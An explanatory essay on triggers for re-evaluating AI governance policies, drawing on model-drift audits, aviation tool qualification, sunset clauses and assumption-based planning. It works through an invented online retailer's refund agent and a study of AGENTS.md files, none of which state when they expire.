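# When AI governance policies stop being valid: triggers for re-evaluation

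## What does it mean for an AI governance policy to go stale?

An AI governance policy is a written set of rules for what an AI system, or the organisation that builds or uses it, may do. People write these rules for particular circumstances, such as the model's known abilities, what it can access, and the law at the time. A policy goes stale when those circumstances change so much that the original reasons for it no longer support it, even if its wording hasn't changed and staff still follow it.

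It is hard to tell from a policy's text that it has gone stale. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, a study of how long fairness audits of language models stay accurate, Facchini (2026) points out that nothing in an old audit result shows that it has expired. The same is true of a policy, so readers have to look at the model, the setting and the law to know whether it still holds.

### The kinds of governance document

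A governance document is any text that sets what an AI system or its developer may do. Laws have the widest reach. The EU AI Act applies its high-risk duties to AI systems in general, not to particular named models. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to get an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring. Lawmakers use general wording so that a rule can outlast any one product. The evidence of compliance is much narrower, as Facchini notes, because an audit describes one model on one date.

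A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards. One is the ability to give significant help to people with a basic technical background who want to make chemical or biological weapons. The framework governs the developer and has little bearing on whether a customer's chatbot handles refunds correctly.

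An organisation's own policy on AI use sets out which systems staff may use, for which tasks and with what checks.

An approval that rests on a safety case is even narrower. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the method to the British nuclear industry of 1965 and quote a standard definition that requires the system to be safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The approval therefore covers only the application and environment in the argument. They also object to how AI developers have borrowed the method. In older safety-critical industries, engineers maintain the safety case from the start of development until the system leaves service, whereas the work on frontier AI mostly concentrates on justifying a release.

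The lowest-level governance policy is the instruction file of an AI agent, a model that acts through tools such as e-mail or a payment system. This file may be a system prompt, the standing text that an operator puts before every conversation, or a file such as AGENTS.md, which coding agents read when they open a software project. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, treats these files as full governance documents and argues that they matter because an agent acts on them without a programmer first turning them into code. A programmer who builds ordinary software from an incomplete specification may notice the gap when the text doesn't settle what the code should do.

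### A retailer's policy, January to June 2026

An invented example will serve throughout. An online shop in the EU uses an AI agent to answer customers. In January 2026 the management adopts a policy of four sentences:

- The agent runs on the supplier's model that the shop tested in January 2026.
- The agent may propose refunds of up to 100 euros.
- A member of staff approves each refund before any money moves.
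- Customers who want to withdraw from a purchase use the shop's form or write an e-mail, and the agent directs them there.

By the end of June, the supplier has replaced the model, a software change lets the agent issue refunds on its own, and a new legal duty on withdrawals applies.

The new model undermines the sentence about the January test. A model update is any change that a supplier makes to the model behind a service, and customers may not notice it. Facchini distinguishes "version drift", in which the model stays the same but the supplier changes its infrastructure, safety filters or default settings, from "product drift", in which the supplier replaces or removes the model behind a name. On 8 October 2026, for instance, Google announced in a changelog that requests for gemini-3.7-flash now went to gemini-3.8-flash. Nothing in the model's responses indicated the change. The providers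 in the study promised anywhere from no notice to six months' notice before removing a generally available model.

Facchini had language models decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. Of the four models tested in September 2025, only one was still available under its old name by the same route a year later. That model had originally given founders from elite universities about 17,000 euros more than others, but the gap was now about 13,000 euros. A repeat five weeks later produced nearly the same lower figure, which makes a fluke less likely, though Facchini cannot tell what the provider changed. The successor models also favoured elite founders, but by different amounts, so an auditor relying on the old numbers would have identified the preference correctly but misjudged its size.

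The retailer's January test is therefore weak evidence about the June model. The case for the 100-euro limit is also weaker if management chose that sum because it found the old model's error rate acceptable.

The shop might ask whether the new model is better. One way to find out is a capability evaluation, in which testers give the model a set of tasks and score the results. The score depends on how hard the testers try to draw out the model's abilities. Anthropic (2026) admits in the public log of changes to its framework that some of its earlier evaluations lacked basic techniques for this, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best.

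Training compute is a cruder measure. It is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, each roughly one addition or multiplication. Compute is easier for developers to measure than ability, but it doesn't reflect better algorithms, which get more out of the same number of operations. Effective compute counts those improvements as if they were extra computation. In an example from Anthropic, tripling both compute and algorithmic efficiency increases effective compute ninefold. A retailer will seldom learn either figure from its supplier, but it can run the new model on a few hundred of its own old refund cases.

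The agent's new power to issue refunds undermines the sentence on staff approval. This is a change in the deployment environment, meaning the tools, permissions, data, monitoring and users around a model in use, and not in the model itself. In January the agent could not move money, so the payment system enforced the approval. In June the approval depends on the agent waiting for it. Staff may still approve every refund, and the sentence may still be true, but the safeguard is weaker than the one management agreed to.

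Both changes are familiar. Murphy (2026) reported in *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* that technology leaders named model changes and agent permissions among their AI challenges for 2027.

According to ECC Finland's *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function*, online stores have had to offer consumers an easy-to-find withdrawal function in the place where they concluded the contract since 19 June 2026. Customers can still withdraw by form or e-mail, so the January sentence on withdrawals is still true but now incomplete. An agent that mentions only the form and the e-mail address steers customers away from the function that the shop must now offer. The management could have foreseen this, because the EU adopted the underlying directive on 22 November 2023, according to Lexgo's *The online withdrawal button*, more than two years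 before the shop wrote its policy.

### Validity, triggers and re-evaluation

A policy is valid as long as the facts and assumptions behind it hold well enough for it to do its job. A policy that is no longer valid in this sense can still be binding. The retailer's policy binds employees until management withdraws it, whether or not it still makes sense.

Many changes do not affect a policy's validity. Zietsman borrows a test from DO-330, an aviation standard for the software tools that engineers use in certifying aircraft software. Under DO-330, a tool needs a fresh qualification if a change affects the relationship between its output and the certification objectives, whatever the size of the change. By that test, the shop can redesign its whole chat window without re-evaluating the policy, but must re-evaluate it immediately after a one-line edit to the agent's payment permissions. The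 applicant must also show that a new environment is equivalent to the old one. Zietsman argues that AI governance has the opposite default, in which a policy that doesn't mention expiry is treated as permanently valid.

A staleness condition is a statement in a governance document of what would end the document's validity until someone has re-evaluated it (Zietsman's term is "epoch limit"). The trigger is the observable fact that sets off the re-evaluation. For the retailer, the supplier's notice of a new model would be an event-based trigger, and 1 January 2027 would be a time-based one. An assumption-based trigger applies when a stated assumption fails, such as the assumption that the agent cannot move money, even if nobody knows which day it failed.

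Zietsman derives the assumption-based trigger from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers can verify that its neural network matches a reference table across all inputs, but the safety argument also assumes perfect sensors and cooperative intruding aircraft. If the sensors are poor, the argument fails no matter how well the network matches the table. Zietsman admits that this trigger is less mature than the other two, because someone has to monitor the assumptions and decide how far reality may depart from them.

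Re-evaluation is the check that follows a trigger, and it ends in renewing, amending or withdrawing the policy. It can take weeks, and a fallback rule determines what applies in the meantime. For example, the retailer might restrict the agent to answering questions while staff handle all refunds by hand. Without such a rule, employees have to improvise, and it is easiest for them to carry on as before.

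### Breaking a policy, outliving it and revising it

Suppose a clerk approves fifty refunds in February without reading them. The policy is sound, but the clerk has broken it, so the remedy is training or discipline.

In July, by contrast, staff read every refund, nobody exceeds 100 euros, and the agent sends customers to the form as the policy directs. A manager who checked the shop's conduct against its refund and withdrawal rules would find no fault, yet the shop relies on an untested model and gives customers incomplete information about their options. Enforcing the rules more strictly would make things worse, because the employees' obedience is part of the problem. The two failures can also happen together. If the agent pays out a refund that nobody has approved, someone has broken a policy that had already gone stale.

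A policy can be revised after either failure or after neither. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed in its log that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval in its framework had run out. In the same update it lengthened the interval to six months, saying it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The delay was still a breach of the old rule. Outsiders may reasonably wonder whether a company in this position has corrected a bad rule or relaxed an inconvenient one, and a dated log with reasons at least lets them debate it.

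Past decisions should stay tied to the policy version that applied at the time. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a design for software that enforces company policy on AI agents, uses the old policy to replay an old request and the current policy for a live one. A refund that staff approved in March remains correct under the January policy even if the July version would forbid it.

### Automatic expiry and the duty to review

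Legislatures faced the problem of outdated rules long before AI, and their main device for ending them is the sunset clause. *Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022) defines this as a clause that sets an expiration date on a law or some of its provisions, with expiry either automatic or subject to a decision of the legislature. Such clauses appeared in English statutes by 1500. A review clause is milder and obliges someone to assess how the law is working. Under section 14A of Britain's *Interpretation Act 1978*, ministers who make regulations may include a duty to review their effectiveness within a set period, or a provision for the regulations to "cease to have effect" on a set day.

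A rule stays in force if a required review is missed, but a rule with a sunset clause lapses unless someone acts to keep it. Most Australian regulations lapse automatically on the first 1 April or 1 October on or after the tenth anniversary of their registration, unless they are exempt or the government defers the date (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, 2025). The EU AI Act requires review instead. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) cites Article 112, which provides for periodic review and revision. Legislators can also combine the two. British ministers announced in 2011 that they would review new regulations within five years and, where a sunset clause applied, might also have to renew them to keep them in force (Parallel Parliament, 2011).

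Giving a policy an expiry date does not guarantee that anyone will reconsider it carefully. Molloy and colleagues studied emergency and counter-terrorism laws and found that sunset clauses often failed to keep contentious powers temporary or to prompt a meaningful review. In their view, the clauses work only when they are well drafted and accompanied by a substantive review.

Both devices usually follow fixed dates, which suits AI poorly. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives its top mark for adaptability only to countries that add review triggers tied to specific technological advances, and ranks regular review alone one step lower. In the retailer's case, an annual review in January 2027 would have come more than six months after all three changes. Automatic expiry on the day of the model swap would have caught the first change, but it would have left the shop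 without a policy for its agent that afternoon unless the management had written a fallback rule.

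## What should a policy say about when it stops being valid?

A policy that lapses when the model is swapped helps the retailer only if somebody notices the swap and knows what to do that day. A promise to "review this policy when circumstances change" ensures neither. The policy needs to state which changes matter, who watches for them, and what the agent may do in the meantime.

### The parts of a staleness condition

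Zietsman wants every governance document to list its assumptions, the events that end its validity, an interval after which someone must revalidate it even if none of those events has occurred, and the person responsible for starting the revalidation. None of the 34 agent instruction files that Zietsman scored contained any trigger for revalidation. For a system in daily use, this minimum still leaves out who decides the outcome, which fallback rule applies before the decision, and which changes everyone may safely ignore.

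A triggering event has to be something a particular person can observe. "The supplier's changelog lists a new model for our service" is a good trigger, but "the model becomes more capable" is a poor one because colleagues can disagree about whether it has happened. Some systems change a little every day, such as an agent that looks up answers in a growing collection of documents. For these, Zietsman suggests a threshold, such as an update to the collection beyond a defined size.

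A time-based trigger prompts a review even when the people monitoring for changes have missed one. *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, advises project teams to set the date of the next assessment before a system goes live, in proportion to the system's potential impact on people. After launch, the team compares its earlier assessment with what has happened and sets the next date.

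Each trigger also needs someone to watch for it. *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways*, a study of long-term climate planning, treats this as a question of who should monitor what, when and for whom. It is easy to forget the "for whom". An IT technician may know within minutes that the agent has a new permission but not realize that anyone in management would care.

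The person who decides on a change should not be the one who wants it. Zietsman points to DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, under which evidence must pass review by someone other than its producer. A small company can easily do the same by having the managing director decide and the IT lead supply the facts.

Finally, the list of harmless changes keeps the clause usable. If every edit to a web page started a re-evaluation, staff would soon stop reporting edits.

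Zietsman's provisional scale makes staleness triggers mandatory only for systems in the EU AI Act's high-risk class, which would not normally include a shop's chatbot. That seems too lenient for an agent that handles money, but for a chatbot that only gives opening hours, a fixed date in the policy is probably enough.

### Three cases from aviation

Aviation has the most detailed rules for deciding whether an old approval still holds after a change. DO-330, for example, covers software tools such as programs that check whether source code follows a project's coding rules. Engineers may skip the same check by hand if they qualify the tool, which means establishing that they can trust it. According to *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013), the committee behind the standard wanted assurance that tools are at least as dependable as the manual work they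 replace. The standard has five qualification levels, and in aviation the level depends on the damage that a tool error could do.

Suppose the engineers qualified the code checker for one aircraft system and now want to use it again.

The engineers can reuse the earlier work if the tool's version, operating environment, supporting data and user requirements are all unchanged, and the new project doesn't need a higher qualification level. Even then, they have to declare the new use. Pothon notes that a tool is only qualified for a specific system, and that companies can't reuse one without further work. Similarly, if the retailer wants its refund agent to handle warranty claims as well, the test results may carry over, but nobody has approved that use.

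In the next case the tool stays the same but its environment changes, for example because the engineers upgrade their workstations. They then have to show that the developer's test environment still represents their own, and review their own acceptance checks. Pothon considers this probably the most important part of the rules on reuse, because the user can do the work without the tool's developer. At the lowest level, the user can complete the whole qualification without any data from the vendor. This is encouraging for the retailer, which can't look inside its supplier's model either but can test it on its own refund cases.

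When the tool itself changes, the engineers carry out an impact analysis to determine what the change affects and which checks they must repeat. They may need to repeat very few checks if a new version of the code checker prints its reports in a different format, but almost all of them if it reads the source code differently.

In all three cases, whether the approval is still valid depends on what the engineers relied on when they gave it. They skipped the manual check because they believed the tool would catch violations. A one-character error in the tool's rule file can switch off a rule, and then that reason no longer holds, while a complete rewrite of the menus doesn't affect it. The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to whether the engineers' reason still holds. An organisation can apply this test only if it wrote its reasons down. If the retailer's management never recorded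 why it chose 100 euros, nobody can later work out whether a new model undermines the choice.

### Who has to prove that the approval still holds?

According to Zietsman, DO-330 treats a qualification as invalid after a change until the company seeking certification shows that it is still valid. Zietsman would like AI governance to adopt the same default for high-stakes systems.

The aviation sources support part of this. Zietsman cites Pothon for the three cases, but Pothon describes them more mildly and gives no general rule that a change makes a qualification invalid. After a change of environment, the impact analysis "may be limited" to the points above. After a change to the tool, it identifies "any needed" repeat checks, which could be few. Zietsman also requires an identical qualification level for unchanged reuse, while Pothon allows the same level or a lower one.

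The American regulator's guidance falls somewhere in between. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a company that qualified a tool under an older standard should carry out an impact analysis if the tool or its environment changes. For verification tools at the lowest level, the company should also reverify or requalify the tool. The guidance makes the applicant responsible for producing the evidence, so Zietsman is right about who bears the burden. It is also voluntary, because a company may show compliance with the regulations by other means.

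The FAA also considers past performance, which Zietsman's three cases leave out. A company that wants to reuse old airborne software unmodified must first review how the software has performed in earlier installations and plan how to resolve any safety-related problems. Unchanged software can therefore lose the benefit of its old approval because of what people have learned about it. An AI policy should likewise count a serious incident as a trigger for re-evaluation, even if the model, its permissions and the law have not changed.

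Aviation practice therefore supports a duty to analyse each relevant change and assigns that work to whoever benefits from the approval. "Invalid by default" is Zietsman's own, stricter reading. That reading is easier to apply in aviation than in a shop. A code checker is used on the ground while the aircraft is still in development, so if engineers stop relying on it for a month, they can do the checks by hand and lose only time. The retailer's agent has customers waiting, so if a change suspends its approval, the shop needs a fallback rule immediately.

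There are still good reasons to put the burden of proof on the person who wants to keep using the system. That person usually knows what has changed, can run the tests and gains from a favourable answer. If critics had to prove that the policy had failed, a lack of evidence would favour continued use, and the easiest way to keep an approval would be to avoid testing.

Who has the burden of proof can determine whether an agent stays in use, even when the evidence is the same. Suppose the shop's January test used 300 old refund cases, the old model got six wrong (2%), and management was willing to accept an error rate of up to 5%. At the usual 95% confidence level, six errors are consistent with a true error rate of about 0.7% to 4.3%, so the old model passed. The new model gets nine wrong (3%), which is consistent with a true rate of about 1.4% to 5.6%. If the IT lead must show that the rate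 is below 5%, this result isn't good enough and the shop has to test more cases. If a sceptical colleague must show that it is above 5%, the new model stays.

### Assumptions that fail gradually

The three DO-330 cases all start with a change somebody made. ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, shows why a policy also needs triggers that don't depend on somebody making a change.

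The safety argument depends on a correct neural network, perfect sensors, cooperative aircraft and limits on how sharply aircraft manoeuvre. Zietsman describes an approach in which engineers keep these conditions in an assumptions register and treat the register as the specification.

The share of uncooperative aircraft in a region could rise gradually over three years without any new software, new regulation or accident. An event-based trigger would never go off, and an investigator could not identify the day on which the safety argument failed.

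No sensor is perfect, so if the approval in this example assumed perfect sensors, it would already be invalid before the first flight. An assumption needs a stated tolerance, such as a maximum sensor error, before anyone can tell whether it has failed.

The retailer's policy makes an assumption of this kind. It relies on staff approval, which only works if staff have time to read what they approve. In January the agent proposes about ten refunds a day. As more customers use the chat, this rises to twenty in March and sixty in May, all for the same clerk. Nobody has decided to change the process, and the clerk may still be trying to read each proposal. The policy can include a limit such as "no clerk handles more than 40 proposals a day", because "staff have time to read each proposal" is too vague to monitor.

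### Signposts and tipping points

Military and climate planners have worked for decades on how to choose what to watch. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, a report by the research organisation RAND, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) developed a method for the US Army, which was trying to plan up to thirty years ahead as the Cold War ended. Planners start with an existing plan and look for the assumptions about the future that it depends on, rather than trying to predict the future. An assumption is important if the organisation would have to change the plan significantly if it turned out to be false. It is vulnerable if a plausible development could make it false within the planning period.

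Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, the 2002 book that grew out of the report, calls important assumptions "load-bearing". Those that are also vulnerable deserve most of the attention, such as the retailer's assumption that the supplier will keep the same model running. The assumption that customers will keep wanting refunds is load-bearing but hardly vulnerable, while the company that supplies the chat window's icons could easily change without affecting the policy.

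For each such assumption, the planners define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly indicate a change in its vulnerability. A signpost must also be hard to fake. Dewar and colleagues found the clarity requirement hard to meet. In one of their scenarios, the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman. A single UN intervention would not show that this had happened, and they doubted that interventions in three of the next four conflicts would. Signposts for weapons technology were easier to define because outsiders can see a demonstration or a new system in service.

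Both problems affect the retailer. If clerks reject fewer refund proposals in May than in January, the agent may have improved, or the clerks may have stopped reading. The retailer can tell which by putting a few deliberately wrong proposals in the queue and counting how many the clerks catch. The model's name is also a weak signpost, because suppliers can put a new model behind an old name. Running a fixed set of test cases every week gives the retailer a second source of evidence.

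Planners then develop shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. To shape events, the shop could negotiate a contract that guarantees three months' notice of any new model. As a hedge, it could train two more employees to handle refunds by hand, because a fallback rule is useless without the staff to carry it out.

Dewar, who developed the method, reports that a typical application turns up at least one or two load-bearing assumptions that planners had not realised they were making. In late 2000, a manufacturing company's plans appeared to depend on continued economic growth, which surprised its head of planning. The market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn. Dewar and colleagues conceded in the original report that no short-term result can prove a planning method works, and the best support they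 could offer was that planners found it useful.

Assumption-based planning helps an organisation find what to watch, but it gives less guidance on where to set the threshold or what to do next. A later method from Dutch water management addresses both. *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) recounts how a new set of climate scenarios had forced the Netherlands to change regulations and update existing plans. Planners wanted a method that depended less on the current scenarios. They first asked under what conditions a measure would stop working, such as the sea level at which a flood defence would no longer be enough, and then asked when those conditions might arrive.

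*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) defines an adaptation tipping point as the conditions under which an action no longer meets its clearly specified objectives. The action's "sell-by date" is when it reaches that point. This date differs between scenarios, and planners need only a rough estimate, such as about fifty years, but possibly forty or sixty. Planners also map the actions that could follow. In one illustrative map, the current policy begins to miss its targets after four years. One possible replacement would last only about five more years, while two others would last the full century in every scenario.

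In this method, a trigger is a critical value of something the planners monitor. Some responses to a trigger leave the basic plan alone, and others adjust it. A full reassessment is for cases where the analysis and assumptions critical to success "have clearly lost validity". Similarly, if errors rise, the retailer could cut the limit from 100 euros to 50 while it investigates, and stop using the agent for refunds only if errors rise further.

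The trigger has to be set below the tipping point so that the shop finds out in time to act. If management can accept 5% of proposals being wrong, it might set the trigger at eight errors in a batch of 200, or 4%. An agent whose true error rate is still 2% will reach eight by chance in about one batch in twenty, while one that has slipped to 5% will reach it in nearly four out of five. A lower trigger would catch a decline sooner but cause more false alarms, so the choice depends on how much a needless re-evaluation would burden the shop.

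Haasnoot and colleagues reviewed 238 publications on adaptive pathways and found that the approach was moving from theory into practice. Nearly all of that experience concerns climate adaptation, where the sea rises slowly and planners have years to respond. Error rates and workloads also change gradually enough for tipping points to be useful. But a supplier can replace a model in an afternoon, and the shop needs an event-based trigger for that.

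### The retailer's clause in full

Had the retailer's management used these ideas in January 2026, it could have added the following to its four-sentence policy:

1. **Reasons.** We adopted this policy on 12 January 2026 for these reasons. The agent runs on the model we tested this month, which got 6 of 300 old refund cases wrong; we accept an error rate of up to 5%. The agent has no means of moving money. Staff have time to read every proposal. Until 19 June 2026, the law requires no withdrawal route beyond our form and e-mail address.
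2. **Events.** We will re-evaluate the policy if the supplier changes the model, if anyone asks to change the agent's instructions, tools, permissions or data, if a new legal duty on refunds or withdrawals is three months away, or if the agent pays out money without approval.
3. **Assumptions.** We will also re-evaluate it if staff find eight or more wrong proposals in a batch of 200, if they approve more than one of the five false proposals that the service manager plants each month, or if any clerk handles more than 40 proposals a day for two weeks.
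4. **Date.** If nothing else has happened, re-evaluation starts on 1 January 2027.
5. **Watchers.** The IT lead checks the model's name and the agent's permissions every working day. Each Monday the IT lead also runs 50 fixed refund cases and treats six or more changed decisions as a change of model. The service manager keeps the counts in paragraph 3, and the legal adviser checks for new duties every month. All of them report a trigger to the managing director the same day.
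6. **Decision.** The managing director renews, amends or withdraws the policy within twenty working days. Anyone who wants the agent to go on handling refunds must show in writing that the reasons in paragraph 1 still hold, or that something equally good has replaced them. If the director misses the deadline, the fallback rule applies until there is a decision.
7. **Fallback rule.** From the trigger until the decision, the IT lead blocks the agent's access to the refund system. The agent answers questions and staff handle refunds by hand. If the only trigger is the date in paragraph 4 or a law that does not yet apply, the agent may continue until the director's deadline or the day the law applies, whichever comes first.
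8. **Harmless changes.** Anyone may change the colours, logo or layout of the chat window without a re-evaluation, provided that the model, its instructions, its permissions, the withdrawal links and the staff approval screen stay as they are.

The clause is several times longer than the policy, mostly because it includes names, numbers and deadlines that staff would otherwise have to settle in the middle of a problem. Writing down the reasons also helps immediately. To draft the sentence on withdrawals, the legal adviser has to look up the law, and so finds the duty that starts in June and knows that the policy will need an amendment in the spring.

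### Three changes under the clause

In March the marketing team changes the chat window's colours and moves it to the other side of the page. Management approved the agent because of its test results, its lack of access to money and the staff check. None of these depends on how the window looks, so the team goes ahead without asking anyone. If the same project also redesigned the approval screen so that "approve" was already selected, that change would require a re-evaluation, even though the marketing team might consider it the smaller part of the job, because clerks would be more likely to approve proposals without checking them carefully.

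In April the supplier replaces the model. The IT lead sees the notice, or sees on Monday that nine of the fifty fixed cases now have a different outcome, and blocks the agent's access to the refund system. The impact analysis then covers each of the written reasons. The January test no longer counts, because it measured another model. The agent still can't move money, because the payment system prevents it whichever model is running. The clerks' workload is also unchanged, at least until the new model proposes refunds more often. So the IT lead has to repeat the 300 refund cases and check a sample of answers about withdrawals, but can leave the payment controls alone. If there are six errors again, the director can renew the policy within days. If there are nine, the IT lead has to test more cases or propose a lower limit.

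In May a developer asks for permission to let the agent pay refunds without approval, so that customers get their money faster. Under DO-330's categories this is a change of environment, because the model is the same one the shop tested. Testing it on more refund cases wouldn't help much, because even a perfect score would leave the shop without the approval step that stopped the agent's mistakes from costing money. Management accepted a 5% error rate on the understanding that a person would catch most of the errors.

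The developer therefore has to offer a replacement for the lost safeguard. A limit of 20 euros per payment, a daily ceiling and a person who checks the list every evening might be enough. Management would also have to change the sentence on staff approval, because the policy forbids what the agent would now be doing. Under the clause, the re-evaluation starts when someone asks for the change, so the shop has slower refunds for a few weeks. If it started only once the change was live, the director would be reviewing payments that the agent had already made.

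### Unknown changes and unpredictable systems

One objection is that the most damaging changes are the ones nobody thought to list. Zietsman agrees that an author cannot specify unknown changes in advance, and relies on re-evaluation to deal with them. When experience reveals a new kind of change, the organisation adds it to the document. Dewar also accepts that planners cannot identify every way a plan might fail.

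That reply is reasonable, but it only helps after somebody has noticed the change. Assumption-based triggers help earlier, because people can see that an assumption has failed without having foreseen the cause. The US Army's plans once assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. Dewar and colleagues list several ways this assumption could have failed, including a request from the Europeans to leave and pressure from American voters. It failed because the threat disappeared, which planners would not have picked as the most plausible cause. Anyone watching the assumption itself would still have known that the plan needed another look. Similarly, eight wrong refunds in a batch of 200 trigger a re-evaluation at the shop, whether the cause is a secret model update, a new type of product or a trend of returning shoes.

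Planners can also get better at imagining changes. For the Army study, Dewar and colleagues asked sixteen experts to imagine that they had been asleep for thirty years and had to work out what the Army was now for. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world, and the questions showed which changes the experts thought could matter. A shop could run a similar exercise over lunch. Dewar also recommends showing outsiders the list of assumptions and telling them that the planners could think of no others, because a newcomer will often add one that seems too obvious to mention.

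Some failures will get past all of these checks. Suppose customers discover that the agent accepts computer-generated photographs of damaged goods, and that the photographs also convince the clerks. The number of rejected proposals stays flat, the clerks catch every planted error, and the model hasn't changed. Unless someone spots the losses in the accounts, the shop won't find out until the scheduled review date. The objection is therefore a good reason to keep the time-based trigger even where the other triggers are excellent. It also shows that a policy isn't necessarily sound just because no trigger has fired.

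Another complaint is that a language model can respond differently to the same request on two occasions, so no document can guarantee what it will do. Aviation has run into this problem too. A 2021 report from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which Zietsman quotes, describes the link between requirements and implementation in machine learning as "statistical rather than deterministic". Aviation's usual method of tracing each piece of code to a requirement fails for such a system.

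Zietsman concedes that a complete document can't control the behaviour of an unpredictable system, but argues that stated triggers give people an auditable reason to step in that they would otherwise lack. This answers the objection as long as the clause is addressed to people. The retailer would be unwise to put its fallback rule only in the agent's system prompt and trust the agent to stop proposing refunds. In the clause above, the IT lead blocks the agent's access, which works whatever the agent tries to do. Because the agent is unpredictable, one strange answer proves little, so the retailer counts errors over 200 proposals and changed decisions over 50 test cases.

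The clause can still fail if a watcher forgets to check or a director renews the policy without reading the report. There is also no direct evidence yet that governance documents with staleness conditions lead to fewer failures. Zietsman's scoring method measures whether the conditions are present, and Zietsman acknowledges that showing whether low scores matter would require data on actual governance failures.

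## Do AI policies in use say when they expire?

A staleness clause like the retailer's would be unusual today. The most direct evidence comes from AGENTS.md files, which give instructions to coding agents. *Structural Quality Gaps in Practitioner AI Governance Prompts* (Zietsman, 2026) scored 34 public ones for completeness. The later paper on aviation rescored the same files and also checked whether they stated when they would stop being valid, and none did.

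### How Zietsman scored the instruction files

In April 2026 Zietsman searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for files with that name. Each file needed at least one edit in the previous six months and more than ten lines of substance. Files that only pointed to another document were exempt from the length rule, including one that pointed to a document that didn't exist. Zietsman left out files that a tool appeared to have generated, and kept one copy where several projects used nearly the same text.

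Because of the six-month rule, every project's file had a maintainer who could have added an expiry condition. The rule also excluded abandoned files, which are the most likely to be out of date.

Zietsman looked for five things: a definition of finished work, criteria for judging its quality, limits on what the agent may do, different handling for different kinds of data, and a check before anyone accepts the result. A file scored 1 for each item it stated explicitly, 0.5 for each it only implied, and 0 for each it left out. "Analyse the codebase and provide your findings" scores 0.5 for defining finished work, because two agents could disagree about when they were done. An instruction to record a finding, with its severity and line number, for every changed file scores 1.

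Three AI models (Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini) each scored all 34 files, which gave 102 totals. Of these, 38 were below 2.5 out of 5, Zietsman's threshold for calling a file structurally incomplete.

That 37% depends heavily on the rater. Claude scored half of the files below the threshold and Codex nearly half, but Gemini scored only five below it. Gemini's average score was 3.68 and Claude's was 2.24. The threshold is also inconsistent. Under the scoring protocol, any total below 3.0 is incomplete, but the results use 2.5. Zietsman accepts that nobody has yet worked out how to calibrate the scores.

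Zietsman wrote the file with the highest score, 4.67, and disclosed this. The raters didn't know who had written it, but someone who designs a checklist tends to write documents that satisfy it, so the score isn't evidence that the checklist can be used to identify good files.

### A uniform zero

The second round added two principles, internal consistency and what Zietsman calls contextual currency, which requires a file to state when it needs revalidation. Five AI raters from two model families gave all 34 files 0.00 for contextual currency. One of those files belonged to Zietsman, who designed the checklist but had not written an expiry condition.

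In this round, 32 of the 34 files (94%) scored below 3.5 out of 7. The increase from 37% exaggerates the difference between the rounds. Since no file earned anything for currency, each needed 3.5 of the other six points, or 58%, to reach the threshold, up from half before. The new panel was also stricter: its average scores on the original five principles add up to 2.02, compared with 2.81 in the first round. Finally, the 37% was a share of file-rater pairs rather than of files.

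The zero is much more reliable than either percentage. A lenient rater gives credit for things that a file half-states, and these files apparently didn't even half-state an expiry date. The files are public, so anyone could check this by searching them for a review date in an afternoon. There is a small doubt because the first panel had three model families and the second had only two, so at least one had dropped out. If Google's dropped out, the most lenient rater never judged expiry.

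Zietsman acknowledges that designing an instrument and then using it to find a gap is somewhat circular. This casts more doubt on whether the finding matters than on whether it is true. The files lack expiry conditions regardless of who designed the instrument, but Zietsman decided that a good file should have one.

It is also hard to generalise from 34 files. Even if Zietsman had drawn them at random, as many as one file in ten could have such a condition without any appearing in the sample. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular and active GitHub projects in October 2026, and 6,006 of them had an AGENTS.md or the similar CLAUDE.md. About half of the projects with instructions had rules about the instruction files themselves. This broad category probably includes some rules such as "update this file when you move a folder". Such a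 rule helps to keep the text accurate, but it is not quite a staleness condition, because the old text stays in force if nobody follows the rule.

Coding instructions are also a narrow class of policy. Programmers can catch an agent's mistakes through tests and code review, and they often notice a wrong instruction while working. A shop's customers don't have these safeguards against an outdated refund policy.

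### Whether the omission does harm

Many developers update their instruction files even though no expiry condition prompts them to. Zarzycki found that 82% of projects had edited their instructions after creating them, and Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, also describe active maintenance. But in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026), 24 of 100 files had never changed. None of those 24 projects was dormant, and two had made more than 1,500 changes to their code since creating the file.

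An edit doesn't show that anyone reconsidered the rest of the file. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which CLAUDE.md files tended to accumulate instructions over time, and recording the reason for an instruction made it easier to remove later. Yet 74% of the instructions in Zarzycki's census, like the retailer's 100 euros, came without a reason.

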